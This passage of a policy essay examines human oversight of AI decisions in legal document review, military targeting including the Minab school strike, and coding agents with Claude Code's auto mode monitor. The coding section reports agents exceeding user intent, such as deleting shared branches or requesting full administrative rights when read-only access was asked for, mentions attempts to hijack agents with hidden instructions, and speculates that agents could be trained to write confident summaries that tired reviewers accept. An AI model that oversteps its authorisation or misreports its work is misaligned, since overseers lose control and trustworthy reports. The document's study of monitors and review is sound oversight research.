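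Courts also have not settled who may see the prompts. The parties in the Cerebras case agreed to disclose all their prompts, and any changes within three business days, but Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as confidential work product. *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used prompts to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record of them.

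None of these decisions establishes how well the AI identifies relevant documents. Cameron recounts in *Gen AI TAR* that, in the test on the opioid archive, the law firm Redgrave reported that Relativity aiR found 88 percent of relevant documents, compared with 64 percent for an older tool combined with a team of 24 people. The expert's random sample of 1,000 documents contained only 73 relevant ones, so the confidence intervals are wide, at 78 to 94 percent for the AI and 52 to 75 percent for the older tool and team. Cormack and Grossman also object that the junior lawyers could reject what the older tool had found, while nobody filtered the AI's choices. When they let the junior lawyers filter both, the AI found 60 percent of relevant documents and the older tool still found 64 percent. They recommend a rival method of their own in the same paper, but their objection is sound.

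### What the lawyer can truthfully sign

Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a response to a request for documents certifies that it was made after a reasonable inquiry. The rule doesn't require the lawyer to have read everything. In the example, the lawyer can truthfully describe how the team collected the documents and what the software did with them. The lawyer can also say that an expert checked 3,000 documents without knowing their origin and that the review found an estimated 87 percent of all the relevant documents, but not that any particular unread document is irrelevant.

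Cigna's medical directors signed individual denials they had not examined. A lawyer who certifies a sampled review makes a more modest claim, which an opponent or a judge can test by drawing another sample. Like a partner who delegates citation checking, the lawyer is still responsible for making sure that someone competent does the work.

The certificate is reliable only if the sampling is sound. If a poor review has a 20 percent chance of passing each time, and the lawyers draw a new sample whenever it fails, it has a 67 percent chance of passing within five attempts. The lawyers should therefore fix the sample size and the standard in advance, and disclose any samples that failed.

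Certifying the process also does little for someone harmed by a particular error. A plaintiff can still lose because the review missed the decisive email, even if it found 87 percent of the relevant documents. If an insurer checked its denials this way, it could account for its overall error rate, but each patient it wrongly refused would still need a way to have a person review their claim.

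## Military targeting: approving AI-suggested strikes at high tempo

A commander who approves a strike on the wrong building cannot take it back, so armed forces put several checks between the first suspicion that a place is a military target and an attack on it. AI now does part of this work. In 2026 it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day, and American missiles apparently hit a girls' school that day.

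### From a suspected target to a strike

Details differ between countries and commands, but an American strike that is planned in advance goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | Who does it | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Find a place or person that may be a military target | Intelligence analysts | Searching images and other data |
| Describe its use, exact position and surroundings | Target analysts at the intelligence agencies | Combining many sources in one file |
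| Check the evidence, the law and the list of protected sites | Other analysts, planners and military lawyers | Searching for records that contradict the file |
| Choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians | Weapons planners | Comparing options |
| Approve the strike | A commander with authority over that kind of target | Ranking the targets |
| Strike | Crews of aircraft, ships or launchers | Passing on target data and warnings |
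| Assess the result | Intelligence analysts | Comparing images from before and after |

Strikes likely to kill more civilians usually need approval from a more senior commander, which is a form of escalation. If a target may soon move, staff go through the same steps in minutes.

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) explains that Maven's algorithms pick out potential targets from satellite and other intelligence data, while Anthropic's language model Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. Both are decision support systems, which give information to the people who decide, unlike weapons that can select or attack targets by themselves.

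AI mostly speeds up the work that comes before approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, has said that AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. If an analyst needs ten hours to prepare a target and a commander needs ten minutes to approve it, one commander can keep up with 60 analysts. If AI cuts the preparation to ten minutes, the commander can keep up with only one. The military then needs many more people with the authority to approve strikes, or each of them has to spend less time on each strike.

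### Command responsibility and "appropriate" judgment

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The US government has explained that no single level suits every situation, which is reasonable because a system that shoots down incoming missiles has to react before anyone could read a file. But the phrase sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per person. Because the directive is about autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it also has little to do with a strike in which a crew fires an ordinary cruise missile at a target from Maven's list.

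Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Commanders are also directly responsible for the attacks they order. But an honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, so the doctrine may not cover errors caused by hasty review.

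The parties to a war must also take all feasible precautions in every attack, whether or not anyone commits a crime. This duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog notes. The article requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

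### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have algorithms search drone footage. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study by Emelia Probasco of how the army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in exercises. A targeting cell of about 20 people could work about as efficiently as one with some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

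The comparison covers staff and output, and gives little indication of how often either group chose the wrong target. Much of the earlier work was probably collecting and copying information, which software can do well. But some of those 2,000 people would have known a particular town, or noticed that two reports contradicted each other. The smaller cell has a hundredth as much human attention for the same number of targets.

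The best-known account of hasty approvals is an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

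The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand before relying on the system, and found about 90 percent correct. If so, the army knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong. A check that only confirms the target's sex would stop very few of those errors, since most people wrongly marked as militants would presumably also be men.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army can check their account. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure. Practice can differ greatly from the rules, as the signatures of Cigna's medical directors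 showed.

### A strike every four minutes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute. That averages about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the 38 days.

People may have had more than four minutes to examine each target, because many people can work at the same time and much of the work can take place before a war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

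If a thorough review of each target took an analyst ten hours, reviewing all 13,000 would take 130,000 hours. About 340 analysts working ten hours every day could do that during the 38 days, and 33 analysts could do it in the two years before. The strikes would come equally fast in both cases, so the number of strikes per day is very weak evidence of how carefully anyone examined the targets, unless we also know how many people did the work and when they started.

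Targets prepared early can become outdated as buildings change use, and the ten hours do not account for this. If one military building in 500 turned civilian each year, a list of 1,000 targets that had no errors when it was reviewed would contain about two civilian buildings after one year and about 20 after ten. Someone therefore has to check each target again shortly before the strike, which slows the tempo.

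At half an hour per target, ten analysts working ten hours a day could recheck 1,000 targets in five days. Some sites would take longer, and new satellite images may not be available for every target. Still, a country that chooses when to start a war can usually set aside five days beforehand for these checks.

### What happened in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

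Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. In a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), 25 senators cited reports that at least 175 people had died, about 120 of them children. They wrote that if this is true, it is the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missile is strong. Officials told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to US forces. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) adds that the investigative group Bellingcat identified an American Tomahawk missile from video and satellite images. In July, President Trump called it "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake had led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be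 conclusive.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that the building was inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. The school also had its own website, so people could find out what the building was without secret sources or years of training.

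### The note and the warnings

Everything known about how the mistake happened comes from officials who have spoken to reporters, mostly anonymously. According to The New York Times (2026), data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as a military target. In 2019, an analyst reportedly noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but the database still did not change.

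The analyst had the expertise to recognise the error but no effective way to correct it. In Gaube and colleagues' terms for oversight, noticing and understanding worked, but intervention failed. In another letter, from late July, U.S. senators ask what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for others to review it afterwards. More analysts or more time per target would have made little difference if corrections still ended up in the wrong system.

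The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

It would help to know how many of the targets carried such a warning. If most did, commanders may have begun to treat it as routine, much as users of coding agents stop reading permission prompts. If only a few did, commanders could easily have set those targets aside for a day. Either way, bypassing the warnings would be a deliberate choice by people with authority, rather than something a tired reviewer missed.

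A rule that sends riskier strikes to more senior commanders would probably not have caught this error. Planners estimate civilian harm partly from what they think a building is, and they would expect few children in a naval building, so the wrong label would have made the strike look less risky. Breast screening has the same weakness when the AI overlooks a tumour and gives the scan a low score. The age of the intelligence would have been a better reason to look again, because it doesn't depend on the label being right.

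The Pentagon also had fewer people whose job was to prevent such errors. Congress had created an office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, according to The Public's Radio. *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing, Fears Grow*, a Guardian article reposted by RSN, reports that the military has since closed or reduced units that review civilian casualties. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had failed to implement its plan for reducing civilian harm, according to the opinion site ScheerPost (2026). These reports don't establish that a larger staff would have found the school in time.

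### An inquiry without a published result

According to Lawfare, a general outside the chain of command led the formal investigation. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April. In May, Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators proposed to block much of the defence secretary's travel budget until Congress receives the findings (AP, 2026).

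In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which of the leaked explanations the investigators accepted, or whether they found any individual at fault.

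### Did AI pick the school?

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The public still has no official answer. The Decoder writes that Maven, which uses Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't establish that the school was one of them, because it could have been on a target list for years.

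In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which probably resulted from a common human error. By September, the reported explanation had changed. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the unreleased review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The newsletter's headline overstates the role of AI, which its text lists as one of several causes.

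Both accounts can be true. Völkerrechtsblog argues that human error in targeting is hard to separate from AI, because the software shapes how people see the intelligence. A wrong entry from an old database looks the same on Maven's screen as a correct one from last week. An analyst collecting the evidence by hand might have come across the school's website. But an analyst in a hurry might also have copied the old entry, and people made mistakes like this long before AI.

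The episode is also the best argument for using more AI. Software that searched every database, connected or not, and the open internet could have found the 2019 note and the school's website in seconds. The same tools that find targets could look for reasons not to strike them. Whether that helps depends on what the military has them search for and how it handles the results, since the system reportedly produced a correct warning in Minab.

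### Whether faster targeting is more accurate

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, tests the claim by supporters of military AI that it makes strikes more accurate as well as faster. It examines early American experience in Somalia, where special forces began using Maven in December 2017. The analysis finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and reports that civilian harm increased after its introduction.

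The increase in civilian deaths is a fair reason to doubt that Maven's benefits are proven, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The US military keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms. In 2017, the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. More strikes under looser rules could kill more civilians even if each strike became slightly more accurate. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without Maven, and only the military has the data for that.

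Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that it was a threat. Better detection gave the commander one more decision to make in very little time.

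The case for speed is much stronger when AI warns aircraft crews of threats than when it selects targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, said that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A crew that learns of an air defence missile 20 minutes late may already be dead, while a false alarm usually means only a detour. A mistake in target selection can kill a classroom of children, and waiting a day to strike a fixed target does little harm. It therefore makes sense to accept fast, imperfect warnings for pilots but require slower approvals for strikes on fixed targets.

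### What a commander can answer for

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They are surely right if approval means agreeing to an item on a screen. But a commander can be accountable for a strike without repeating the analysts' work, just as a law partner doesn't have to look up every citation personally.

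A commander could approve 100 strikes on the condition that one analyst has checked each site against images from the past month and a second has searched for schools and hospitals nearby. Approval might then take only a minute per target. The commander could still explain afterwards why it was reasonable to trust each file, provided the analysts had actually done these checks. Software can enforce much of this by blocking any target checked against older images, unless a named officer records a reason for an exception.

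The duty to verify a target applies to each attack, so checking only a sample of the files would not be enough, although it can be for lawyers who certify a document review. A commander can't meet the duty by showing that 99 percent of the targets were correct, which would still leave 130 of the 13,000 wrong.

If CNN's report is accurate, the commanders in February had a workable check and bypassed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time available, and a unit under fire can check very little. But the attackers had planned this war for weeks, so lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking a fixed building hit on the first day.

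Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Prosecutors would need to know who saw the warnings and what they believed about the site. International courts have also applied different standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, refers to intentionally directing attacks at civilians. A commander who ignores a general warning about old data, with no idea that a school is involved, may have been careless but not criminal. The state can still owe an explanation and compensation.

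### Assessment after strikes

American analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that analysts completed the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike. CENTCOM had not ordered the third by early July, although sources said this was almost always done soon after a notable strike.

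A Tomahawk that flies exactly to the coordinates in its file has hit the intended target, even if there is a school at those coordinates. An army that measured accuracy this way could report excellent results while its target list got worse. To find wrong targets, analysts have to check the file, preferably against evidence that the people who wrote it did not have, such as local news or reports from residents.

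Militaries could thoroughly review a random sample of strikes as well as those that make headlines. By the rule of three, if 1 percent of targets were wrong, reviewing 300 random strikes would very probably find at least one. The first error found might have a cause that affects other targets, such as a database that nobody had updated since 2015. Commanders could then suspend every remaining target from the same source, which could save many lives early in a campaign.

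This only works if the findings reach the people who are still choosing targets. CNN's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews from the Minab investigation, so only a handful of officers could see them while strikes on Iran continued. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and could not run alongside it, and that it needed time because the failures went back years. The need for independence justifies keeping investigators apart from the units involved, but not withholding a warning about old data from commanders who may be about to use it.

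## Coding agents: developers approving hundreds of commands

A coding agent writes and changes software by running commands on a programmer's computer. Some commands only read files, while others delete data or change a system customers are using. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, therefore used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. It displayed the command and waited for the user to accept or refuse it.

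Coding agents generate many approval requests because they work in small steps. To fix one bug, an agent may edit a file, run the tests, install a missing component and run the tests again, and several of these steps can need approval. Many developers also run more than one agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work.

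Most of these commands are harmless, so users get into the habit of approving them, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent.

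Many users also turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had set a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check on the commands the agent runs.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

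Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
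| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they refused only six, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The testers were worst at catching the commands for which a second check was most needed, perhaps because these commands looked less dangerous to everyone.

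Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' poor result, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the late group would contain more of them, and each person's attention may have fallen by less than the figures suggest. This matters for anyone using these numbers in a mathematical model of how a reviewer tires.

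### Paid testers and real projects

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Developers would probably be more careful with a database they had spent years building. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these testers still missed most of the dangerous commands.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. This makes the test harder but more realistic, since most real sessions probably contain no dangerous commands. Real mistakes can also be harder to recognise than a "clearly dangerous" command. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. A reviewer would have to know what the user meant in order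 to recognise the mistake.

The experiment doesn't report how often either side blocked harmless commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, an earlier version of the automated check blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, which suggests that the current version didn't get its score by blocking almost everything.

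Anthropic published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans from 14 August. It has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. Its other evidence also supports auto mode but is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

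Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the automated check still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of a separate result, that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded.

The 13.6 percent figure may well be wrong for developers working on their own code, but the 75-percentage-point gap is so large that the automated check would probably still do better on routine prompts. The experiment doesn't show how the check compares with an expert who reads every command carefully. In its earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for such a person.

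### Planting errors to measure reviewers

The experiment used planted errors, like the known abnormal slides that laboratories can mix into routine smear reading. An organisation that plants errors doesn't have to wait for a real disaster or argue afterwards about whether the decision was wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest routinely planting errors for people who oversee agents. When a reviewer misses them, the organisation can give that person a break, other work or more training. Suppose a company plants one dangerous prompt a week for each of 20 developers. If the developers catch 80 of the 200 prompts planted over ten weeks, the team's detection rate is probably between 33 and 47 percent. For a single developer who catches four out of ten, the range is 12 to 74 percent, which is far too wide for a performance review.

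Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes. Developers whose pay depends on the score may also learn to recognise the planted prompts instead of the real dangers. If a company plants errors often, reviewers come to expect them and may pay more attention. That is good for safety, but it makes the measured rate a poor guide to the rate in teams that never see a planted error.

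Planted errors can also test automated checks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve its automated check. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The second test was necessary because an update can introduce new mistakes while fixing old ones.

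### Plans get more attention than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of individual commands. People seem to read the plans, and fewer, larger decisions seem to get more attention.

The comparison between plans and commands isn't quite fair, because a developer may reject a plan just to get a different design, while most commands are harmless steps that nobody has a reason to refuse. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to plant equally serious mistakes in both plans and commands, but Anthropic's experiment covered only commands.

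A good plan also doesn't guarantee safe steps. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A plan to "set up billing access" would have looked fine. An automated check flagged the role because it gave far more power than the user had asked for. This suggests having people judge the plan and software check each step against what they approved.

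Developers already rely on plans more than is safe. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They put a lot of effort into drafting plans with their agents, then often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did. They rarely watched agents at work, and the study describes three other shortcuts they used when reviewing the results:

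- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's explanations for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

Relying on tests can be sensible, because a good test checks every new version equally thoroughly. One participant thought that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. Experts would then decide what the code must do instead of reading it, but this fails if the tests leave something out. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is harder to defend, because the developer can't independently judge the result. One participant had more confidence when two different agents gave similar answers, but both agents can make the same mistake.

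One developer took no shortcuts and approved every line only after reading it, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes, where errors matter less. Twelve of the participants worked at the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the study is a poor guide to how people oversee agents that run for many hours. But it helps explain why asking people to review everything fails. Each time an agent fixes a mistake, it may change other parts of the code, and the developer has to start the review again.

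### Twice the output and no more reversals

The best study of a real company found no decline in software quality as agents produced more code, at least in the measures it had, which is surprising if reviewers miss so much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it into the product.

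The company reached the goal after ten months. Developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

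The number of pull requests that got careful human review rose, although the percentage fell. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, mostly because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention, and most of the extra pull requests got no human comment.

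Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If the lost human review had been catching many serious errors, this share should have risen. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught them instead, or human reviewers had never caught many. Either explanation suggests that quality does not always fall when people review less.

Reversals are a coarse measure, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to notice a fault and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it, so the measure misses hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes addressed old bugs or new ones, and the company did not assign AI use at random. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but quality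 could still be declining slowly in the code that nobody reads.

Human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period studied. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI code. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30 percent.

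### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff have the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and identify human attention as the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 percent of the time in their sessions waiting for a person.

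*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. The company calls this "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. The share was highest in infrastructure, at 29 percent. These percentages measure sessions, not working hours.

Hochstein also gives the report's estimates that reading a week of one's agents' output at 250 words a minute would take 12 hours in marketing and communications and 424 hours in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of it. Someone has to decide which parts are worth reading, though much of the output probably isn't.

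One engineer complained that agents request help with trivial matters as urgently as with emergencies. An operator who answers requests in the order they arrive will therefore leave urgent ones waiting. Employees have tried using another agent to sort the requests, which is a form of machine screening.

Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But a company that sees its agents idle 80 percent of the time has a strong incentive to remove approvals.

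Software companies that hire fewer junior people could also run short of experienced reviewers later, as could law firms that hire fewer associates. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. In an earlier Anthropic staff study, one employee said that junior colleagues now came with questions less often.

### What machine screening leaves for people

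Auto mode is a form of tiered review. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo later. The second AI model checks everything else. It gets the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something dangerous. Developers who judge an agent's work by its plan could be persuaded in the same way.

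The check has two stages. The first makes a quick decision and blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions. The second reviews the blocked actions in more detail, which reduces false alarms to 0.4 percent but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested this on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of them, and the two stages together missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent.

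At these rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions and ten were dangerous, the check would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. About two dangerous actions would go ahead unseen. Reviewing all 48 blocked actions at three minutes each would take a person 2.4 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. One in six of the reviewed actions would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, which should make it easier to stay alert.

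In practice, even fewer cases reach a person. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents tires people in the short run and erodes their skills in the long run. Users have to do their own work while approving the agent's actions and following a record that grows faster than they can read it. Training could make this worse. If a company treats every approval as a sign of success, it may train its agents to produce confident summaries that a tired person will accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't measure it.

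Screening answers the first part of this argument well because it removes most of the routine approvals that tire people out. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks that save human attention for decisions that need judgment. But screening may make the loss of skill worse. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A developer who gets one request after two hours may need more than three minutes to work out what the agent has been doing.

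For routine commands, screening still seems clearly better, because the testers reviewed them so poorly that giving up their review loses little. The argument is weaker for plans and finished code, where people still reject proposals and write comments. An organisation could use the time it saves on commands to review plans and code more carefully, but this won't happen automatically, since it could use the same time to run more agents.

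### Who answers for what the screen lets through

When a developer approves each command, we at least know who agreed to it. But if developers stop only about one dangerous command in seven, their approval is closer to the signatures of Cigna's medical directors than to a real review. In auto mode, nobody approves individual commands, so responsibility has to be based on something other than that approval.

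Anthropic states that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice is sensible, but users must recognise which changes are high-stakes. Many will keep the default, which Anthropic said in October it would extend to most of its Claude apps on several plans.

It can also be hard to establish what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. After an accident, the company could blame a vague instruction, while the user could reply that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Settling the dispute requires a record of the instruction, the command and the check's decision.

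Anthropic should answer for the accuracy of its published error rates and for testing each new version of the check, because users cannot do this themselves. The organisation that uses the agent should answer for most of the rest. Its administrators can choose the mode for everyone, decide which systems an agent may reach, and require a named person to approve changes to the most important systems, with enough time to read them. A developer who gives a clear instruction and checks the finished work could then explain their part honestly without claiming to have read every command.

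The organisation can also limit the damage in advance. Willison responds to the remaining risk by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that has only a copy of the customer database cannot delete the original. Such limits make some tasks impossible, but they protect against commands that neither the screen nor the reviewer would stop. There were 110 such commands among the 1,053 in Anthropic's experiment.

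## AI laws: what they require of human reviewers

The AI laws now in force in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam require human oversight, but they don't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, set a minimum time per decision or specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. By contrast, American law limits how many cervical smears a person may read in a day.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

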